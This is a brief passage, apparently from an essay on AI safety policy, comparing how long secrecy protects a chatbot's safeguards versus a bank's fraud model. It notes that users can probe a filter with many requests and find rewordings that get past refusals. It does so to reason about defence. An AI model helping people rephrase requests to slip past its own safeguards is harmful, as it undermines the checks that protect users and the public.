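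That secrecy would probably protect an AI safeguard for less time than it protects a bank's fraud model. A thief with a few stolen cards gets few attempts, whereas someone testing a chatbot can easily send many requests and learn the filter's limits from the answers. AI companies can measure the effect of secrecy better than banks can, because they can record how quickly blocked users find a new wording when the refusal gives a reason and when it doesn't.
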